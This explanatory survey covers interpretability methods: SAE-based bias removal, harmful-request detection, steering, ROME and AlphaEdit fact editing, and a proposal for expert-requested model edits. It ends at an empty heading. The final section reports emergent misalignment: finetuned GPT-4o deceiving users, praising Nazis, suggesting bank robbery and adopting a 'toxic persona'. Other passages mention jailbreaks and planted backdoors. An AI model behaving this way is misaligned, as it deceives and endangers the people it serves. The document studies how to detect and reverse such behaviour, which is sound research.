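SHIFT needs features that people can understand, rather than balanced examples. Machine-learning researchers rated the 30 most influential features in the biography task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons for comparison, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

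SHIFT also needs a judge who knows which features the classifier should use. "Husband" is easy to judge, but parenthood is harder. One nurse's biography in the collection mentions that she is a mother of two and keeps up with her boys. This is irrelevant to her nursing skill, but parenthood could be a legitimate clue in a family therapist's biography. The people who judged the features here had also built the biased data, so the experiment does not show how well someone would do without knowing which cue to look for.

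### Deleting the words works too

Gender is unusually easy to remove from English text, because so much of it is in a few words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a much simpler correction, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biased biographies and train a new linear rule on what is left. The new rule reached 93.7 per cent on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

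This result depends on which layer of Pythia the rule gets its activations from. Deleting the words gave 93.7 per cent at layer 1 but only 86.5 per cent at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used. Without balanced data, a developer might not know that layer 1 was the better choice.

The post's other experiment explains why this crude method works. Ten of the 55 removed features came from the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent overall and 72.3 per cent for the worst group, close to the result for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Most of SHIFT's success therefore came from features that amount to a list of gendered words, which a person could write without an SAE.

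In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Marks agreed that the task had been easier than expected and was less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But Marks still maintained that once somebody knows about an unwanted cue, SHIFT can remove it without labelled data that isolates the cue, which almost no other technique can do. Another participant doubted that this situation would arise in practice, since developers willing to put so much work into interpretability could collect better data instead.

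The disagreement is about whether there are important cues that nobody can delete from the text or vary in the data. One plausible example is the difference between a correct answer and a convincing one, which no list of words captures. The post suggests testing SHIFT on such cues.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a problem that is harder to reduce to a list of words. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

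The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that had not appeared in training. One detector was an ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The others could use only one or a few SAE features. The researchers expected the SAE detectors to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

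The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features fitted the training data and similar test prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

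SAEs did help in one respect, because their features showed irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have relied on the brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found spurious cues about as well with simple methods that used no SAE. They also found no way of combining SAEs with other detection methods that consistently improved on those methods alone.

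DeepMind's team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, citing its own experiment, other groups' negative results and the known defects of SAEs. Marks objected that the experiment had tested a different idea: that a detector generalises better when it depends on few concepts. Even a perfect SAE might fail that test, Marks argued, and a fairer one would let a person decide which features the detector may use, as in SHIFT. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

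The linear probe is the better tool for a developer who only wants to catch harmful requests, and it takes little compute. But it does not show which concepts it relies on, so nobody can review them and remove the irrelevant ones.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

SHIFT removes features, but people also use SAEs to add concepts to a model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of getting a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. It tested Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, so each concept had at least one feature that was supposed to match it.

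The other methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, which cost less than a cent to generate. Difference-in-means, one of the simplest, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it and steers the model along the difference. The researchers also tried finetuning (training the model further) and telling the model in the prompt to include the concept.

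A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it followed the user's instruction ($r$) and whether it was fluent ($u$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{u}}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't raise its overall score by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" until the answer no longer makes sense.

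Prompting did best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a later benchmark, which tested control over the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two tests used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

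Bad labels may explain part of the SAEs' poor results, because AxBench chose features by their existing labels, which may not match what the features do to the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches among the features that strongly affected the output. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all of them.

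With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did not match prompting. But the method now needed labelled data and used only the concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, so the result does not show that SAEs can steer towards any concept a developer might choose.

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so Jørgensen and Hansen also consider prompting a somewhat unfair rival to steering. But a developer who wants the model to mention baseball will still find it easier to ask. Steering would have to offer some other advantage, such as an effect that a user's prompt cannot override, and AxBench did not measure that.

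### SAEs with random parts

All of these studies compare SAEs with other methods. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared them with SAEs that had been prevented from learning properly. The researchers made three handicapped versions:

- one with random feature directions that stay fixed,
- one with directions that can move only a limited distance from a random start,
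- one in which random weights determine which inputs activate each feature.

Heap and colleagues had earlier randomised the target model but not the SAE. Here the target models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, were not randomised.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
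| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test copies feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

The handicap was sometimes mild, so these results are less damaging to SAEs than they look. The close scores for reconstruction and editing come from the version whose directions could move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Such a direction can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a real feature perpendicular to the starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The stricter versions did worse, scoring about 0.6 for reconstruction and 0.57 to 0.63 for editing. Even those scores are high for SAEs with so much left to chance, but with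 more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. In a method like SHIFT, a judge cannot remove a rare cue that the SAE never separated from other features.

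The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". If a new type of SAE clearly beat the random versions, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

### A benchmark built on SHIFT

Developers compare new SAEs using SAEBench, a standard set of tests, one of which automates SHIFT. This test trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. A program then chooses and removes the features most closely associated with gender, so nobody has to judge them. The score measures how much of the bias disappears.

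Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether better SAEs get higher scores. Chanin compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one that used the true features, on artificial data with 16,384 known features. When the test removed ten features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. The correlation between score and true quality was 0.65 with ten features removed and −0.64 with 500 removed.

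A plausible explanation for the negative correlation is that a perfect SAE might represent gender with a single feature, so removing 500 would also remove 499 that the classifier needs. In a poor SAE, gender is spread over many features, so removing 500 does less harm. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the score for removing 500 features fell as the SAEs trained for longer, as if training had made them worse.

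Random variation was another problem. Five runs of the ten-feature test on the same SAE gave an average of 0.174, and Chanin calculated that two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.031 for a single run of each to distinguish them. Chanin advises against using this test or a related one. The most reliable test examined was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' detection experiments, which uses 113 datasets, compared with two in the SHIFT test, but it still did not reliably distinguish variants of one type of SAE.

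A higher score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a new SAE would make SHIFT work better. SHIFT itself may still work, because a person who inspected 500 features would not remove all of them.

### Looking for causes nobody has suspected

The comparisons with linear probes and prompting all start from a concept someone has already named. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful requests, and a prompt has to mention baseball. SAEs need neither, because they learn their features from unlabelled activations, and their defenders mostly value them for finding things nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, also conclude that SAE features can still be useful for exploration, even where a probe better predicts a known property.

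Marks and colleagues had tried this on a large scale. They grouped passages by what happened inside Pythia as it predicted the next word, then traced a circuit for each of thousands of groups without deciding in advance what to study. One group seemed to involve a single skill, predicting the word "to" before a verb, but its circuit showed two separate mechanisms, one for phrases like "excited to" and another for phrases like "asked us to", where an object comes before "to". They did not measure how often such circuits were correct, and they regard that as an open problem.

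Smith and colleagues also expect SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, as they were for finding the brackets in the training prompts. One of the DeepMind researchers cautioned in the LessWrong discussion that it is still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that study only a model's inputs and outputs. Those methods don't require access to the model's activations or training an SAE first.

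## Editing a stored fact, and a plan to let experts request edits

SHIFT corrected a classifier by setting features to zero every time the model ran. Correcting a wrong fact seems to call for a more lasting change, to the weights that store it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a way to make such changes, mainly in GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons GPT-4 later labelled. They looked for the place where the model recalls a fact, then rewrote the fact there. In their best-known demonstration, they edited a larger model, GPT-J, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the model wrote as if the destination were Rome.

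### Finding where the model recalls a fact

The search, called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It uses three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input, so the model loses most of its information about the subject.
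3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored activation carried information that the model needed. Over 1,000 facts, the probability of the right answer averaged 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted one. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

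In further tests, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for ten attention layers. Restoring one MLP layer's output did almost nothing, so the model seems to assemble a fact over several layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers look up what the model has learned about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the sentence.

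### Rewriting one weight matrix

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats one weight matrix $W$ in a middle MLP layer as a memory. Multiplying $W$ by a key $k$, a pattern of activations that represents the subject of a fact, gives a value $v = Wk$, which represents what the model has learned about that subject.

ROME can edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It first computes the tower's key by averaging the activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over about 50 short random texts that end in the name. It then searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes it as a tower.

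The last step changes $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and disturbs other memories as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the other keys and those of $V$ their values. If $W$ already fits them as well as a matrix can, it satisfies the standard least-squares condition

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should solve the same problem with one added constraint:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

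With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the condition becomes

$$\hat{W} K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first condition from this one and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ gives

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where the formula for $\Lambda$ follows from the constraint. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. That is what "rank one" means. The researchers estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

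An invented example shows what $C$ does. Keys and values have two numbers each, and a value's numbers are the scores for Paris and Rome. At first $W$ returns every key unchanged. The stored keys are (2, 0) for the Louvre and (0, 1) for the Colosseum, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Eiffel Tower's key is (2, 1), and its new value should be (1, 3).

The value has to change by (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). Since $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.5, 1) and its product with the key is 2, $\Lambda$ is (−0.5, 1). The update is therefore

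$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares it with a cruder update that leaves out $C$.

| Subject | Before (Paris, Rome) | Update without $C$ | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Louvre | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.5, 1) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.5, 2) |

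Both updates make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the cruder one also makes it place the Louvre there. After the ROME update, the model still places the Louvre in Paris, though by a smaller margin than before.

### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. They used falsehoods because the model gives them a low probability at first, which makes the edits harder. An edit succeeds if the model now prefers the new answer to the old one. It should also do so when the question has different wording, and it should keep the old answer for similar subjects, such as other sights in Paris. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL:

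| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with small weight changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network that predicts weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Finetuning, the simpler method, could insert the new answer just as reliably, but it either changed the model's answers about similar subjects too or failed when the prompt was paraphrased. The scores are somewhat lenient, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

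Results were more mixed when the model wrote free text. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, claims that fit the edit but were made up. Fifteen volunteers found text produced after ROME edits more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text produced after the cautious form of finetuning.

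### The location of a fact hardly predicts where to edit it

ROME's success looked like evidence for causal tracing, since the edits worked at the layers that tracing had identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing each of 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and editing each one at nine layers. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit.

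If location mattered, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong trace there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding each fact's trace raised that to 94.8 per cent.

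ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer except the last, which left little variation for the traces to explain. This is probably not the only reason they explained so little, because the result also held for paraphrases, similar subjects, GPT-2 XL and a second method of locating facts. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. The traces never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

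A likely explanation is that each layer adds its output to a running total. If a later layer adds 3 to the score for "Paris", but an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the score for "Rome", "Rome" still scores higher. Meng and colleagues had themselves suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact.

A developer who traces a fact to layer 18 therefore has no good reason to edit it there instead of at the default layer, and a successful edit does not confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used ROME at the layer a software library sets by default.

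Causal tracing is still useful for describing how information moves through the model. It drew attention to the MLP layers and the last token of the subject, and on average ROME works best at that token. Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts in models of up to 6 billion weights. They think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

### Facts that should have changed too

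*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on LessWrong, reports that after ROME is used to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a question about the sights of Paris still leads the model to the tower. ROME attaches the new location to the key for "Eiffel Tower", and a prompt that never names the tower does not produce that key. The same happened when the post's author changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model answered English when the prompt contained her name, but still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

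Meng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Even with perfect tools, someone would have to decide which other facts should change, such as which tower Paris is famous for.

Edits can also spread too far. An edit about where cheese comes from altered the probabilities for cheddar, feta and gouda, though it did not affect "fromage". In another project that the post describes, researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, and the model then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". A doctor who corrected one fact about a drug would need to know which related facts had changed and which had stayed wrong.

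### Thousands of edits

ROME could make only about ten edits before a model's performance fell, according to the LessWrong post. Its successor MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts, but errors still build up when edits are made in successive batches.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricted the changes to directions that other facts do not use. If $K_0$ contains the keys of the facts to preserve, AlphaEdit projects each change $\Delta$ with a matrix $P$ chosen so that

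$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the earlier example this would be impossible, because the keys for the Louvre and the Colosseum already fill the two-dimensional space. If every key had a third number, 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the others, AlphaEdit would change only the weights that multiply that number. The Eiffel Tower's stored location would change to Rome, and the values for the other two would stay exactly the same.

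In real models, other facts usually use every direction at least slightly. So Fang and colleagues estimated $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treated the directions these facts barely used as free. They then made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches. The measures are the same as before.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
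| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but the score for similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. The mathematical guarantee covers the sampled facts, which may not include the neighbours of an edited fact.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently replicated the main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer.

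| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A model choosing between the two answers at random would score about 50 per cent. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan say it could be an artefact of the evaluation. But separate tests of general ability also showed damage. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of when to refuse a request dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, so correcting facts can weaken a model's safety training.

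The method also did not transfer to every newer model. It worked on Qwen2.5 3B, but on Gemma 2 2B only 45 per cent of the edits succeeded, possibly because Gemma rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the total. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that model's scores were near chance even before editing, which suggests a problem with the test.

### Letting the model write its own answer

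Suresh and Hariharan noticed that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their scores were high. They found a fault in the original code for generating text, but fixing it did not solve the problem for edited models. They could not tell whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or the editing.

A more general reason to distrust the scores is that many tests give the model the beginning of the correct answer and its length. If the new answer is "New York", for example, a test can supply "New" and check only whether "York" comes next. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which editing methods that scored well on such tests did poorly when the model had to write the whole answer unaided.

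CrispEdit is Ikram and colleagues' own method, and they tested it on answers that the model wrote unaided. It starts from a set of general tasks that the edited model should still do well. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the new ones, CrispEdit reduces the error on the edited facts while keeping

$$(\theta - \theta_0)^T H (\theta - \theta_0) \leq \varepsilon$$

where $H$ describes how quickly the error on the general tasks grows in each direction, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Suppose that changing two weights by $a$ and $b$ raises this error by $10a^2 + 0.1b^2$. A change of 1 costs 10 in the first weight and only 0.1 in the second, so CrispEdit would make the edit mainly through the second. AlphaEdit might forbid both changes, because it protects a layer's outputs even where altering them does no harm.

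On Llama 3 8B and a small Qwen model, CrispEdit's edits reduced performance on general tests by an average of less than 1 per cent. Once CrispEdit had computed $H$, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one graphics processor. CrispEdit uses a change's effect on general tasks to determine whether it is safe, so it does not need to trace where the model recalls each fact.

### Erasing a concept

Developers sometimes want to remove a whole subject, such as private or copyrighted material, from a model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, which uses SAE features to find the parts of the weights that express a concept, then removes those parts. Unlike SHIFT, PISCES changes the model permanently.

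*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compared PISCES with other methods on eight concepts, including baseball, gambling and uranium. After PISCES, Gemma 2 2B answered 6.5 per cent of open questions about the erased concept correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 5.3 per cent. After RMU, which finetunes the model without an SAE, the figures were 8.2 and 4.8 per cent, so the SAE made little difference on this measure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that people could also use such methods for censorship.

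### A doctor asks for a correction

All these methods need a specialist to choose the edit and test the result. In January 2026, Fazl Barez of Oxford proposed a system that would let other experts request edits in ordinary language. The proposal, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, uses medicine as its main example, though the intended applications are mostly in AI safety.

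A doctor asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery, and then which biological factors it considered. An investigator, a second language model trained to answer questions about activations, reports that the decision depended mainly on heart condition and age, and partly on hair colour and body-mass index. The doctor objects that hair colour should not matter. An agent turns the objection into a question, "Is hair colour influencing this decision?", with the desired answer "No". It then adjusts the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "No", and checks other cases for side effects.

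The investigator learns from prompts with known properties, such as an instruction to respond as Harry Potter. Barez argues that this makes its reliability measurable, at least for properties like those in its training. But, like a probe, the investigator could detect a patient's hair colour even if the decision did not depend on it. A change to the weights could also make the investigator answer "No" while the recommendation still depends on hair colour. Asking the investigator again would not reveal this. A better test would be to change only the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes.

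Barez divides the work into eight research questions. The last column compares them with the evidence so far.

| Question | What the system would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hypothesis generation | Propose several possible causes, such as age or a general idea of risk | Agents do this for neurons and image classifiers, with some confirmation bias |
| 2. Localisation | Find the components behind this one answer | Attribution graphs gave insight for about a quarter of prompts |
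| 3. Hypothesis testing | Try inputs that separate the causes, such as a young patient at high risk | Good results on artificial classifiers, mixed ones on language-model circuits |
| 4. Explanation for the expert | Describe the cause in medical terms | No test with doctors |
| 5. Targeted intervention | Compare several edits and apply the best | Single methods work on narrow tasks, but no test of an agent choosing for an expert |
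| 6. Verification | Check the fix, its side effects and substitutes for the removed cue | Benchmarks detect some damage, but no test after an expert's request |
| 7. Hallucination detection | Warn when the model is probably inventing an answer | Studies suggest activations can reveal guessing, but Barez reports no test after edits |
| 8. Robustness | Check that prompts or further training cannot undo the edit | Untested for this system |

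The third question matters because a component that seems to represent age may represent risk in general, and deleting it would also delete legitimate medical reasoning. The sixth includes a search for substitutes, since a model that no longer uses a patient's age might use the date of birth instead.

Barez expects such corrections to last, reasoning that a model cannot do something once the necessary components are gone. The agenda includes no experiment to support this, and elsewhere in it Barez acknowledges that networks are redundant and that other routes to the same behaviour may exist or emerge. The agenda also cites an earlier paper by Lo, Cohen and Barez, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*.

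### Would the expert catch more mistakes?

Barez contrasts the plan with read-only tools such as Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders, which answer questions about a model's activations but do not change the model. Their developers measure how accurate the answers are, whereas Barez would measure whether an explanation helps an expert notice a mistake and whether the resulting edit fixes it. The two approaches can work together, and the proposed investigator uses the same basic method as those tools.

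The main measure is the share of planted errors that experts find, along with how quickly they find them and how often they wrongly reject a correct answer. This is a good choice because an explanation that makes a wrong answer more convincing would score badly. For edits, Barez proposes measuring what share of new cases an edit fixes, how it changes unrelated abilities, and whether the fix lasts.

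Barez also treats a successful edit as proof that the system found the right components. But Hase and colleagues found that edits often succeeded at layers where researchers had not located the fact by tracing. To confirm a location, researchers would also have to show that the same edit fails elsewhere.

Researchers would put hidden triggers, biases, false facts or misleading written reasoning in the test models. Some of these faults may be unusually easy to find. Barez suggests ROME as one way to insert the false facts, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the weights that can identify the edited layer. A mistake learned in ordinary training would not leave this pattern.

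The planned comparisons include ROME, MEMIT, PISCES, the read-only tools, the model's own written reasoning and experts working without help. For the correction itself, they leave out two obvious alternatives, an instruction in the prompt and ordinary finetuning on a few corrected cases. Barez rejects prompts as temporary and easy to override, but a hospital could add "ignore hair colour" to the instructions for every patient and remove it the same day if it caused trouble.

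### Who answers for a permanent edit

One of the agenda's examples shows why it matters that an edit can be undone. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The system reports that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, and offers to steer it towards better answers in similar cases. But shortness of breath after a long flight is also a warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which can be fatal. Steering the model towards jet lag could therefore make it more dangerous for the patients the correction was meant to help.

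Under the proposal, the system would show the doctor the predicted effects and ask for approval before changing the model. It would also keep the question-and-answer pairs as a record of faults that other developers could reuse. Barez recognises that experts may disagree or be biased, that separate corrections may interact badly, and that somebody has to decide whose expertise counts. As safeguards, Barez suggests using a diverse group of experts and monitoring the model for gradual changes.

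The agenda does not say who would be responsible if an approved edit harmed a later patient, or who could veto an edit or restore the earlier version. The doctor may understand the medicine but cannot check the change to the weights, and the developer who can check it may not know that the medical advice was wrong. A hospital would need to settle these questions before letting one doctor's objection change the model for everyone. It would also need a record of who asked for each edit and why, because the traces ROME leaves in the weights can show only what changed.

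## Reversing harmful behaviour learned from narrow training

Training a model on one bad habit can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. A follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

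How often the harmful behaviour appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and 6 per cent of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the 20 per cent rate rose to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

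Two control models behaved well on the same questions. One had learned from secure code. The other had learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples had requested that code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The insecure code alone therefore did not seem to cause the harmful behaviour. Only the misbehaving model's training examples showed the assistant deceiving the person it was supposed to help.

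### Comparing features before and after training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The team scored each model on 44 prompts by counting answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

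They then searched for the features responsible, using an SAE with 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran the original and finetuned models on the 44 prompts and averaged the strength of every feature in each model.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had strengthened and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model towards each feature to see whether it became misaligned, and steered the finetuned models away from it to see whether they recovered. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects, limiting the steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
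4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The feature with the most influence, tenth in the ranking, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction that OpenAI achieved by steering misaligned models away from such features at about 85 per cent.

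Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. One way for the model to fit new training data that contains bad advice is to strengthen a malicious character, which also strengthens that character's other habits. The team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for insecure code, without giving it any malicious text to imitate. It still became misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

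The ranking covered only features that had become stronger. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined those that had become weaker. The feature that had weakened most was strongly active at the start of the assistant's turn and on explanatory text resembling ChatGPT's usual tone. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, and less than 1 per cent of answers were incoherent. But suppressing features of this kind in the original model did little to make it misaligned, so losing the helpful persona does not seem to cause misalignment unless a harmful one replaces it.

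### Noticing the problem early

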